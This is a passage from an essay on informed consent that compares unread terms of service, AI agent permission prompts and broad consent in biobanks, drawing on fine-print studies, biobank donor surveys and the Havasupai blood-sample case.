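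This makes the duty to disclose much wider than the requirement to understand, though the duty doesn't cover everything. The person asking for consent must share what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She need not mention that the chief investigator has a beard, even to a patient who turns out to be terrified of beards, because she has no reason to think it matters. A participant can also validly consent without taking in everything he hears. For example, a patient named Miguel joins a trial after a careful explanation of the risks, and a week later he is astonished to learn that the trial has risks. On this account, his consent is still valid because he knew he was agreeing to an experimental injection.

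Many readers will find that too lenient. Millum and Bromwich soften it by allowing that a doctor may have a separate professional duty to help a patient decide well, and that medical consent procedures serve other purposes besides securing permission. Bair (2026), in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, describes a "reception model" in current practice, on which understanding is a private mental state that is supposed to follow once a patient has received adequate information. Miguel's case shows why nobody should rely on adequate information to produce understanding.

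On Millum and Bromwich's account, a user who ignores a plain statement that an AI agent's replies may include a home address can still have consented to such replies. But if the company knows that replies may include it, has reason to think users would care, and leaves it out of the prompt, the consent is in doubt however carefully the user read. They add that whoever asks for consent should disclose a fact in a way that lets the other person use it in deciding. A sentence on the nineteenth page of an agreement may not meet that standard if users don't read that far.

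### Who reads the terms

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and had 543 people sign up for it. According to PCWorld, these were undergraduates in a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States, who heard that their university was working with the company. NameDrop's terms allowed users' data to be shared with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

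Seventy-four percent of the students chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Reading the policy at an ordinary speed should have taken about half an hour, but the students who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Almost all the students agreed to both documents, and 98 percent missed the clauses about data sharing and the child.

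The students' youth does not explain this result. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, 500 adults aged 50 and over went through a similar sign-up, and 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The students may also have trusted NameDrop because their own university seemed to endorse it. That explanation is harder to rule out, because nobody joining NameDrop had much at stake.

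Records of real shopping avoid that problem. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. The rate is far lower than in the NameDrop study partly because the shoppers had to find the licence, whereas the students had the terms in front of them. But making buyers click an "I agree" box did not meaningfully increase reading in Marotta-Wurgler's related study of 47,399 households, which Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) cite in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*.

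This evidence applies well to an agent's terms of service, which are the same kind of document, but poorly to a two-button permission prompt, which takes seconds to read and interrupts the user at the moment the permission matters. Robb evidently read enough of his prompt to prefer "Allow Always" to "Allow One Time". Browsing records also show only whether people opened a document, not what the 998 in every thousand who didn't open it thought it contained.

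Making privacy notices shorter and clearer may not be enough to help people understand them. *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an experiment in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton used a fake survey about sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy before answering questions about risky sexual behaviour. Some versions used all the recommended devices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, while others used few or none. The policy said that the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurance companies. The devices made no difference to how well people understood their rights or how much they revealed. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, and so was a control group that saw a blank screen.

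Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such disclosures are useless, so he and Chilton circulated their design and predictions before collecting any data, to avoid suspicion that they had fitted the predictions to the results. The result is discouraging for Meta's promise to make its prompt clearer. But the respondents had come to answer a survey and had to get past the policy first. A line in a permission prompt such as "Replies may include your home address" concerns what the user is setting up, so it may work better.

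### What people know about data use

People who accept terms without reading them have to rely on what they already know about companies' data practices. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues tested this knowledge by giving a national sample of 2,014 American adults 17 true-or-false statements about online data practices and the law. Seventy-seven percent got nine or fewer right. About eight in ten did not know that HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, does not stop apps from selling the health data they collect. Turow and colleagues conclude that Americans cannot consent to companies' use of their data.

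That conclusion goes too far on Millum and Bromwich's account. A person can permit an app to share her step count without knowing which law would otherwise have protected it, just as Vincent can permit a biopsy without knowing any medical law. The survey is stronger evidence against valid consent where it shows that people don't know who will receive their data, because someone who believes that her health data stay inside the app has not understood what she is letting the company do. But the survey tested knowledge of commercial data practices, and a person using an agent needs a different kind of knowledge. Robb could have answered all 17 questions correctly and still not have known what Muse would put in a message to a buyer.

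People who are experts in their own work can still misread legal text. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* compared how experts, knowledgeable users and typical users interpret the same policies, and reports mismatches between what the policies mean and what users think they mean.

### What people think they have agreed to

In the studies closest to the dispute over "Allow Always", participants say what a clause permits. *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (Strahilevitz and Kugler, 2016) reports two experiments on large samples of Americans, weighted to match the census. Participants read excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Google and Yahoo, taken from class-action lawsuits over practices such as Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of email contents. Some read an older, vague version, and others read a newer version that described the practice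 explicitly. In some of the lawsuits, a judge had already ruled that the vague wording was not enough to notify users. Participants then said whether agreeing to the policy would allow the company to do what it did.

People who read the vague policies were as likely to think they had authorised the practice as people who read the explicit ones. In both groups, participants generally thought they had, even though they regarded the practices as intrusive. Inattention did not explain this, since many had read the excerpts closely. The University of Chicago Law School's account gives the sample as 1,441 users of social media and email. In that account, Strahilevitz suggests that lawyers look at a policy's language, while other people fill in its meaning from experience and from what they already believe about companies.

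People may think that even vague language authorises practices they dislike, but Strahilevitz's explanation is a reason for caution about concluding that "Allow Always" covers a street address. By 2016 Americans had years of experience with Google and Facebook, and a participant who assumed that Google scans emails was drawing on it. Muse's users had no such experience with Muse, so they had to base their expectations on either ordinary software, which uses whatever one types in, or human helpers, who check first. The experiments also concerned companies that use data for their own purposes, so they do not show what people think they have authorised when a company's agent passes the data to a stranger in their name.

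Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied what happens when the written terms contradict what a seller said. In their main scenario, adapted from a real case, a car dealer sells William a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing" and tells him that he will pay no fees. The contract, which William signs unread, imposes a fee of $2.99 on every payment. Fifty-seven people recruited online, and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools, said how far they agreed with three statements about him:

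| Share agreeing that | Online participants | Legally trained participants |
|---|---|---|
| A court would make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

The samples are small, and the two groups differ in many ways besides legal training, as Furth-Matzkin and Sommers acknowledge. Even so, most of the online participants thought a man had consented to a fee that he did not know about and that the seller had told him did not exist.

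In another experiment, 151 participants judged three such cases, and the researchers varied whether the seller had lied and whether the contract mentioned the fee. One case concerned an "unlimited" calling plan with a limit of 1,000 minutes a month. On a seven-point scale of how far the customer was bound to pay for extra minutes, the average was 4.83 when the limit was in the fine print and the seller had made no false promise beyond the plan's advertising, and 4.90 when the design counted the seller as having lied. When the seller had lied and the contract did not mention the limit, it fell to 2.14. So the unread clause mattered a great deal and the lie hardly at all. (The contrast between the first two versions is weak in this case, since both use nearly the same advertisement, but the car loan and a mortgage case gave the same pattern.)

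The clause also affected what a further 100 participants wrote when asked how they would react in the customer's place. When the fee was in the fine print, 73 percent said they would simply pay and 10 percent mentioned legal action. When the contract did not mention the fee, 15 percent said they would pay and 57 percent mentioned legal action. These answers are hypothetical, and people probably overstate how readily they would sue. But they suggest that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that customers agreed. Someone who discovers "Allow Always" in the settings after an agent has embarrassed them may blame themselves and tell nobody.

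People's judgments about consent don't seem to come only from mistakes about the law. In the last experiment, with 300 participants, some also read that a court might release William from a contract if he had relied on a deceptive statement. This greatly changed their predictions about the court, but made them only slightly less inclined to say that William had consented. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) found a similar mixture of attitudes. People see consent to fine print as compromised, yet they blame the consumer for not reading it.

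### Feeling bound and still feeling wronged

Kirsten Martin's work seems to point the other way. In her factorial vignette study, *Do Privacy Notices Matter?* (2016), respondents rated short scenarios whose details varied systematically, so that she could estimate the effect of each detail. They trusted a website less when the scenario merely mentioned a formal privacy notice, and also when the site violated informal privacy norms, the unwritten expectations people have about what a site will do with their information.

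Across four vignette surveys, Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that people keep strong privacy expectations about information they have already disclosed. Violations of those expectations damaged trust about as much as security breaches did. These results count against the common inference that people who say they value privacy but hand over their data have given up their expectations or never cared much.

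Some people feel bound by terms they have never read, and others expect a company to respect limits that no notice mentions. These may well be the same people, because the studies asked different questions. Strahilevitz and Kugler asked whether agreement authorised a practice, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked mostly about courts, consent and obligation, and Martin asked about trust. Someone can think that by clicking they allowed a practice, and also think that the company shouldn't have done it and trust the company less. In the car-loan study, 62 percent of participants said that William had consented, but only 32 percent said that it was fair to make him pay. Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants likewise thought that they had authorised practices they found intrusive.

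A further reason is that "consent" can mean two things. To many of the online participants it seems to mean performing the act that counts as agreeing, which William did by signing. In Millum and Bromwich's sense he did not consent to the fee, because he thought he was accepting a plan without one and the seller had encouraged the mistake. The argument over Robb's address is about whether sending it wronged him, and his having performed the act of agreeing doesn't settle that, even if philosophers have no business correcting the ordinary meaning of the word. The fairness judgements in the car-loan study bear more directly on that question, and they did not differ significantly between the two groups.

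The surveys are therefore weak evidence that users who accept broad terms have permitted everything in them, though they are better evidence that users will say they have if asked later. Martin's results are also limited, because a loss of trust doesn't prove that anyone exceeded a permission. If a friend borrows a car with the owner's full consent and returns it filthy, the owner will trust the friend somewhat less.

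### Accepting terms and choosing a task

None of these experiments tested an AI agent's permission prompt. Their participants joined a network, bought software or judged a contract, and the objectionable clause, such as giving up a child to use a social network, was unrelated to what they wanted. An agent's user chooses a task as well as accepting terms, and the task often requires some disclosure. Robb, for example, did not have to read any terms to know that whoever bought the keyboard would need an address.

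This can favor the company. A user who has read none of the terms may still understand the important part of what the agent will do, because they asked for it. Someone who tells an agent to book a dentist's appointment knows that the dentist will learn their name and probably their date of birth. That may be enough understanding to meet Millum and Bromwich's standard, in which case the figures on how many people read the terms would not matter.

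But a task also leads the user to expect certain things, and the terms may depart from those expectations. The dentist's patient expects the agent to give her date of birth, but not to explain that she has missed three appointments because of a drinking problem, even if the agent has read this in her email. Robb's task didn't specify whether Muse would check with him before giving a buyer the address. The fine-print studies suggest that if a sentence in the terms settled this point, users would feel bound by it afterwards, but that doesn't show they would have understood it when they accepted.

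A better experiment would test what people take a prompt to mean before anything has gone wrong. Researchers could have users set up an agent to sell something, show them the real prompt, and ask which of these messages they have just allowed: "The item is available," "The price is 10 dollars," "Here is my address," "I'm at home now." Half the users could see the reply template beside the buttons. This design would avoid both hindsight and the habit of treating a signed document as final.

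### When the company knows that few people read

Suppose an agent's terms allow it to share the user's address with anyone who answers an advertisement, and the company knows that hardly anyone reads that clause. On the evidential account, the company has to treat the user's acceptance as evidence of what the user was willing to allow. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely users are to accept the terms if they are willing to have their address shared than if they object.

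When few people read a clause, a user's acceptance can be almost no evidence that they are willing to agree to it. Suppose that every willing user accepts, and that users who object refuse if they have read the clause and accept if they haven't. If two people in a thousand read it, the higher of the rates that Bakos and colleagues found for opening a software licence, then 998 of every thousand objectors accept. A willing user is then only 1,000/998, or about 1.002, times as likely to accept as an objector. If 900 in a thousand read the clause, only 100 objectors accept, and a willing user is ten times as likely to accept as an objector.

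The rate for an agent's prompt is surely higher than the rate for a licence, so the first figure is an illustration, not an estimate for Muse. The figure also applies clause by clause. A user who accepts a selling agent's terms shows clearly enough that they want it to sell things, because they know that part without reading. The company lacks such evidence about the terms they haven't read. Even if it guesses correctly that most users would be happy to share an address, that guess doesn't give it permission to share one.

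The company could reply that a click expresses a willingness to accept the terms whatever they contain. Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants said that the companies had authority to do things the participants found intrusive, which seems to support this reply. But they did not say that they were willing, and their answers may express resignation as much as willingness. Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, make a related distinction in contract law between policy text that adds enforceable terms and mere boilerplate.

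A company's knowledge that people don't read the terms also affects what it owes them. If it believes customers study the terms, it may reasonably think it has told them something by printing it there, but not if its records show that they don't open the page. In that case, in Millum and Bromwich's terms, it has put the fact where it knows the other person will not use it. The company can often fix this easily by moving the one surprising sentence from the terms to the prompt, or by having the agent ask when the occasion arises.

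### When skipping the details is reasonable

Many people who accept terms without reading them have made a sensible decision. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that the average person would need 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks, to read every privacy policy they encounter. Spending that time would be a mistake. People skip the terms because they expect them to be ordinary, because they can usually leave a service that treats them badly, and because they would rather accept a small risk than spend an evening avoiding it. They are exercising judgement, and it would be odd if doing so deprived them of the power to consent.

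Vincent's case supports the reply. He could have looked at the needle but preferred not to, and if he meant to allow whatever medical needle the doctor needed, his consent covers the one she used. A person can permit something while choosing not to know about it. A user may likewise tell an agent to sell a keyboard in the usual way and decline to hear the particulars. This user wants to stop thinking about the keyboard, and could not do so if consent required studying every detail.

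The reply supports the validity of the consent, but it is much less helpful to a company that wants the consent to cover a lot. Skipping the terms is reasonable because people expect them to be ordinary. A household that hires a removal firm without reading the contract has probably accepted the usual exclusions for badly packed china. It has not accepted a clause that lets the firm publish an inventory of the furniture, because if such clauses were common, skipping the contract would no longer be sensible. Likewise, the students who agreed to NameDrop's terms did not accept the clause promising it their children.

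People who skip the details haven't always thought about that decision. In an experiment that Svirsky describes in a Harvard discussion paper, participants could earn more for completing a survey if they shared their Facebook profile. When offered a direct choice between 50 cents and their privacy, 67 percent refused the money. Svirsky concludes that people who value privacy enough to pay for it can still "close their eyes" and give their data away cheaply. A company that sees only the click can't distinguish these people from those who have considered the matter and don't mind sharing.

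The reply is strongest when a detail is ordinary, the harm is small, and looking would have taken more effort than it was worth. Whether looking was worth the effort for Robb again depends on how easily he could have found the template.

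## Whether consent to unspecified research can be informed

Unlike a shopper who skips a licence agreement, biobank donors cannot find out exactly what they are agreeing to, because nobody has designed the studies yet. Even if they read the consent form carefully, they will not learn what a geneticist will want to know from their sample in fifteen years, or who that geneticist will be. Research ethicists have therefore had to decide whether anyone can give informed consent to research that is still unspecified.

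### Why biobanks ask only once

Researchers normally tell each participant what a study is for, who is running it and what the risks are. If biobanks followed that rule strictly, they would have to contact their donors before every study. UK Biobank holds samples from more than 500,000 people, so a hundred studies that each used the whole collection would require over 50 million requests. Some donors move house or die, and others don't want to be contacted. Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, also raises the worry that people who receive repeated requests may come to sign them as a ritual.

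Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent when they take the sample. The donor agrees once to unspecified future research, and a review board usually checks that each new use falls within the agreement (*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, 2025). Since 2018 the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research in the United States, has allowed broad consent even for samples and information that identify the donor. In Europe a broad consent may last up to 30 years, according to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), and the law and researchers' habits can change radically in that time.

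### A different choice, not a lesser consent

In 2006 Mats Hansson and colleagues defended broad consent partly on the grounds that biobank research does a lot of good at little risk. Mark Sheehan, an ethicist at Oxford, also supports broad consent but thinks this is a poor way to defend it. Sheehan (2011) pointed out in a letter to the *BMJ*, *Broad consent is informed consent*, that people weigh risks and benefits differently, and that some care a great deal about controlling their personal information. Telling those people that the risk is low gives them no reason to think that anyone has respected their wishes.

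In a longer paper that year, Sheehan argued that broad and specific consent are the same kind of consent, applied to different choices and held to the same standard. Suppose someone can book a walking holiday on which they pick each day's route, or one on which the guide picks it. To choose the guided holiday sensibly, they need to know how hard the walks may be, how the guide decides and whether they can drop out. They don't need to know each day's route, which matters only to the person choosing it. Similarly, a donor may know everything relevant to deciding whether to let a biobank choose the studies.

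Helgesson reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Broad Consent* (2011), arguing that a donor is informed when she has all the information she needs to make an autonomous decision, and that people differ in how much they need. On this view, if she would donate whether the next study was about asthma or arthritis, telling her which one it was would not make her consent more informed. Helgesson was replying to the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, who had argued in 2004 that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general.

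Helgesson recognises that a donor may fail to imagine a study she would object to. One reply is that participants in ordinary studies run the same risk, since researchers leave details out of every consent process. This is not very convincing, because a researcher planning a particular study knows what will happen in it and can pick out the part that might surprise someone, which nobody can do for a study that doesn't exist. The other reply is that a donor can knowingly accept the risk if someone points it out beforehand. That seems right, though how much the warning achieves depends on its wording. A true but general warning, such as "We cannot predict what studies will take place", won't prompt many people to think about weapons research.

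### Unknown risks and continuing control

The Norwegian medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann had already criticised the 2006 defence in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009). He argues that the main risk to donors comes from information, and that nobody can predict what a sample will reveal or how someone could misuse it. Biobanks usually code their samples by replacing the name with a number, but somebody still holds the key. After the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh was murdered, investigators identified her killer using a biobank of samples taken to diagnose a metabolic disorder. Anyone who says that future research will carry little risk is claiming to know something about studies that broad consent deliberately leaves unspecified.

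Hansson and colleagues also argued that forbidding broad consent would restrict people's autonomy. Hofmann replies that this confuses autonomy with liberty. People may be at liberty to waive every protection they have, but that doesn't make the waiver a considered decision. Hofmann also finds their position inconsistent. By their reasoning, blanket consent should respect autonomy even more than broad consent does, yet they reject it because it might use up samples that are valuable to society. If the public interest can limit donors' freedom to give blanket consent, it is hard to see why it couldn't also limit their freedom to give broad consent.

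Hofmann does not want to end biobank research, and accepts that people may authorise it on limited knowledge under certain conditions. Hofmann calls this "authorisation" because "consent" tends to suggest that all the ethical questions are settled. Hofmann thus concedes most of what Sheehan and Helgesson want. If an authorisation makes the later research permissible, it functions as valid consent, and the remaining dispute is largely about what to call it.

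Hofmann disagrees more substantially with Hansson and colleagues' claim that if donors gave samples for cancer research and never refused other uses, researchers may use the samples in other studies without asking again. Hofmann asks whether someone who agrees to give £900 to cancer research has shown enough goodwill for the charity to take £9,000. A closer comparison would be a charity that takes the £900 and spends it on heart disease. The donor could reasonably object to that too, even though it costs them nothing extra.

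Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian health law scholar, objects on different grounds. In passages that Manson quotes, Caulfield treats autonomy in biobanking as largely a matter of keeping control over something closely tied to personal integrity. On this view, broad consent stops patients from acting on their "continuing right to control their health information". A donor can usually withdraw altogether, but that gives much less control than deciding about each study as it comes up.

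Manson accepts that donors have such a right but denies that broad consent violates it, because giving a fixed permission is one way to exercise it. In one of Manson's examples, someone wants to borrow a camera for a voyage across the Atlantic, where they could call the owner only on an expensive satellite phone. The borrower has good reason to ask for permission that covers the whole trip, and an owner who dislikes the idea can keep the camera. Participants in ordinary studies don't get to negotiate either. If the researchers need four blood samples, a participant who would prefer to give two can only refuse or withdraw. Donors may well want more control than a biobank offers, but that doesn't oblige the biobank to provide it, any more than wanting a free laptop would oblige it to provide one.

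This answers the objection that broad consent takes away a right, as long as people are really free not to donate. It doesn't show that every organisation has a good reason to ask for fixed permission. The borrower asked for it because of the price of the phone call.

### Whether the type of study is enough

Sheehan's and Helgesson's arguments both depend on the claim that a donor's consent can be informed if she knows the type of research and how the biobank approves it, even if she doesn't know the individual studies. That is true when the studies differ only in ways that don't matter to her, but not when the type includes a study she would have refused and the description gave her no reason to think of it. Manson's point that broad consent has limits doesn't help her in that case, because the study falls within those limits.

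Even a rare objection becomes much more likely if researchers use a sample often. Suppose a donor would object to one in every 200 studies that a biobank approves, and that a hundred studies use her sample. If each study carries the same independent chance, the probability that she would object to at least one is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent, compared with half a percent for a single study. She might reasonably ignore the possibility when agreeing to one study, but not when agreeing to a hundred.

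Good governance can largely make up for a donor not knowing the risks of a study, but it is a poor substitute for her knowing what the research is for. A committee can judge whether a study is well designed and whether the data are secure, because the answer will be much the same for every donor, but it can't judge whether the study would offend a particular donor's convictions, since it doesn't know what they are.

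Sheehan could answer that the participant chose to leave the matter to the committee. That is a fair answer if she understood what the committee would and wouldn't consider. By Sheehan's own standard, people need the information relevant to their choice, so people deciding whether to trust a committee need to know if it will overlook something they care about.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, had worked with them since 1963, and in 1989 a member of the tribe asked him to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. The most detailed public record of what followed is the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The court was reviewing a summary judgment against the tribe, so it took disputed facts in the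 tribe's favour.

Genes were a reasonable place to look because, as PLOS explains, researchers had found that the Pima, another people of the region, had a genotype that predisposed them to diabetes. Martin approached Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university, who agreed to help but also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Markow almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and she got it.

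The donors heard about diabetes. Floranda Uqualla, whose parents and grandparents had the disease, recalled telling people that giving blood would help them and that "we might get a cure", according to a New York Times report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). According to the same report, roughly 100 members gave blood between 1990 and 1994 and signed a form that gave the research's purpose as to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow said she had deliberately kept the form simple because English was a second language for many Havasupai and few had finished high school. The court counts more than 200 donors by 1992, so it is unclear what the others signed, if anything.

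The diabetes project soon failed. In November 1991 Markow reported that the donors varied too little genetically for her to attribute the disease to their genes. But researchers at Arizona State, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples, for at least four doctoral dissertations and several papers. Their topics included schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of people from Asia to North America. The Havasupai believe they originated in the Grand Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes that belief as the basis of their sovereignty and of their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

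Martin learned in 2002 that the research had continued, and complained to the university the following year. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but did not get a clear answer. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. The university's governing board then hired a lawyer to investigate, and he produced a 152-page report.

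The tribe and 52 of its members brought separate suits in early 2004. In letters of claim that March, the tribe demanded 50 million dollars and the members 10 million. A trial judge dismissed both cases because the letters did not include facts to support those sums, but the appeal court reversed that decision in 2008. On 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay 700,000 dollars to 41 members, or about 17,000 dollars each, as Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*. The university also returned the blood. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) points out that the settlement set no legal precedent, so the case is much better evidence of what can go wrong with a broad consent form than of what such a form legally permits.

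### Why the wording did not end the complaint

Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* interprets the form as permitting the additional studies. This is right for the schizophrenia research, since schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder on any reading. It is doubtful for the migration research, since the route people took into North America thousands of years ago isn't a cause of any disorder. In its banishment order, the tribe objected to research "for purposes unrelated to diabetes or any other medical disorder", an objection consistent with the form as written.

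The schizophrenia studies are harder to assess because the consent form's wording did cover them. But the form was only part of what the researchers and donors told each other. A member of the tribe had asked for help with diabetes, and the recruiters talked about diabetes. If the donors took "behavioral/medical disorders" to mean diabetes and similar conditions, then on Millum and Bromwich's account they permitted only research on those conditions. On Dougherty's evidential account, a researcher who knew all this could not rely on the phrase alone.

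Markow also had information that the donors lacked. Biobanks use broad wording because they can't describe studies that nobody has thought of yet, but she had already applied for money to study schizophrenia. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the university's review board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, and donors alleged that the researchers had not made the schizophrenia study clear. Martin's warning had given Markow reason to think that it would matter to them. A sentence naming schizophrenia would have been no harder to read than "behavioral/medical disorders", and probably easier. Markow has denied wrongdoing, and because the case never went to trial, no court tested what she and her colleagues told each donor in person.

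The schizophrenia research is weak evidence against broad consent to unknown studies, because it was already known when the donors gave blood. The migration research is a better test, because perhaps nobody had planned it by then. It probably posed no medical risk to the donors, but they still had a strong interest in not contributing to it, and so did members of the tribe who had never given blood.

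### Asking willing donors about particular uses

The Havasupai objected to what researchers did with their samples. In June 2014 Tom Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed Americans to test how common such objections are in the general population. They published the main results in *JAMA* in 2015, and De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) analysed the survey further in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*. They call these objections non-welfare interests, meaning moral, religious or cultural concerns that a person can have about research that will never harm them.

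De Vries and colleagues contacted 2,654 members of an internet panel that a survey firm had recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, and used the answers of 1,599. Respondents read about a fictional biobank in which a committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. Sixty-eight percent were willing to donate for any study the biobank allowed, without further consent. The researchers call this blanket consent, though other writers would call it broad because of the committee.

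The respondents next read that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs. For each of seven possible uses, they said whether they would still give the same consent even if researchers might use their samples in that way:

| Possible use | Still willing |
|---|---|
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs for transplant | 64.2% |
| The evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
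| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might involve developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Willingness fell significantly for every use except stem cells. Of the 1,083 people who were initially willing, 762 (70.4 percent) were unwilling in at least one case. Respondents had mostly understood the description of the biobank, answering an average of 5.1 out of six questions about it correctly, so inattention doesn't explain the change as it might with terms of service. They just hadn't thought of these uses when they read the description.

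The 70 percent figure probably overstates how many people had firm objections. Participants had seven chances to change their minds, after reading that some donors might have reason to. The researchers also divided a six-point scale in the middle, so anyone who moved one point, from just agreeing to just disagreeing, counted as unwilling. Nobody was giving a real sample. In an earlier online survey of 683 Michigan residents, Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner found that troubling examples reduced willingness to give broad consent, but more than 85 percent remained willing. The drops in willingness for particular uses, such as 13 points for commercial patents, are better evidence than the 70 percent figure that the details matter to many people.

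The question about ethnic origins reduced willingness by only four points, though it resembles the research that upset the Havasupai. A biobank that followed majority opinion would hardly think such research worth mentioning, but it may be the most important thing to disclose about a study to people whose claim to their land rests on their account of where they came from.

Some of the results support Sheehan. Before respondents read about any particular use, their general attitude to medical research and their worries about privacy were the strongest predictors of willingness, as one would expect if people giving broad consent are deciding whether to trust an institution. But trust was uneven. Forty-nine percent of Black respondents were willing, compared with 71 percent of white respondents, and Black respondents remained less willing after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to research,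 privacy worries and other characteristics.

The willing respondents' first answer could still have been valid consent, because people can validly agree to something they would have refused had they known more. But a biobank that has seen these results has reason to think commercial use and abortion research are relevant. On Millum and Bromwich's account it should mention them, which it could do in a few lines without designing any studies in advance. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, report that people tend to reject both broad consent and separate requests for every study. People troubled by more of the uses were more likely to call broad consent the worst policy.

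### Donors and people who use agents

An agent's user is in some ways like a donor, since both hand over a series of later decisions without knowing what they will be. Sheehan's argument applies quite well to Robb's sale, and it counts somewhat against Meta. If choosing "Allow Always" meant letting Muse decide what to tell buyers, Robb didn't need to know each reply in advance. But he did need to know the main facts for a choice of that kind, which are how Muse would decide and, in particular, whether it could close a deal and send his address without asking.

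A researcher studying depression typically sees a coded sample and doesn't know whose it is. But an agent that explains a missed meeting by telling the user's manager about a psychiatric appointment has revealed a named person's illness to someone who knows them. Coding can fail, as the Lindh case shows, but an agent's message usually isn't coded at all, because it is about a particular person and would be useless if it didn't identify them. Arguments for broad consent that depend on low risk therefore apply poorly to agents. Sheehan's argument applies better because it doesn't depend on the risk being low.

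Research also benefits the public, while donors and their relatives bear the risks to their information. An agent mostly benefits its user. This is a reason to let users take larger risks with their own information than a research ethics committee would accept on a donor's behalf. It does not justify risks to the other people in the user's inbox, who, like the Havasupai who never gave blood, did not consent. One excuse for not asking donors again is that a cancer study may suffer if too many refuse or fail to reply. That excuse does not apply to an agent selling a keyboard, because if the user refuses to let it send an address, the main result is that the user has to sell the keyboard some other way.

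AI agent users often have a better idea of what could go wrong than biobank donors do, because most people can imagine what would happen if a relative read their email, but few can imagine what a geneticist might do with their blood. Broad permission for one familiar task may therefore be better informed than broad consent to a biobank. This advantage shrinks as the permission covers more, and someone who connects an inbox, a calendar and a bank card for every future task can only guess at the risks, as a donor does.

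Asking again is also much easier for an agent than for a biobank. A biobank may have to trace hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom have died, while an agent has one user, who is often carrying a phone. Manson's sailor had a good reason to want a permission that would last the whole voyage, but an agent that can message its user rarely does. This doesn't mean an agent must ask before every reply, because frequent questions have drawbacks too.

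## What limits a broad research consent after it is given

A biobank that asks its donors for consent only once must protect their interests in other ways for as long as it keeps the samples. Defenders of broad consent therefore rarely argue that a signature alone is enough. In their view, the donor agrees to an arrangement in which someone checks each study and donors can find out what is going on. If the biobank drops that arrangement, it can no longer rely on the signature.

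### Consent, oversight and communication

Bioethicists proposed one version of this arrangement at a workshop held by the Department of Bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Christine Grady and colleagues published the workshop's conclusions in 2015. According to the Ethics Blog (2015), the group found broad consent reasonable, and often the best option, if it has three components. NIH slides list these as an initial broad consent, a process for overseeing and approving later research and, wherever feasible, continuing communication with donors.

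Donors give initial consent when their tissue is collected. Zeiger (2015), in *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent*, lists five reasons for asking them. Asking respects donors and lets them decide whether their samples go to research, whether they accept the risks and burdens, and whether they want to support the goals of research. It also promotes transparency and public trust. At the time, American researchers could use stored tissue without consent once they had removed the identifiers, so the workshop was calling for more than the law required.

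These reasons mostly concern whether to take part in research at all, not which studies to support. Donors seem to agree. The group cited surveys of more than 100,000 people worldwide, most of whom wanted a say in whether researchers used their tissue but cared less about the particular study. The exceptions were some controversial kinds of research, such as cloning and commercial work, and sometimes research with indigenous populations.

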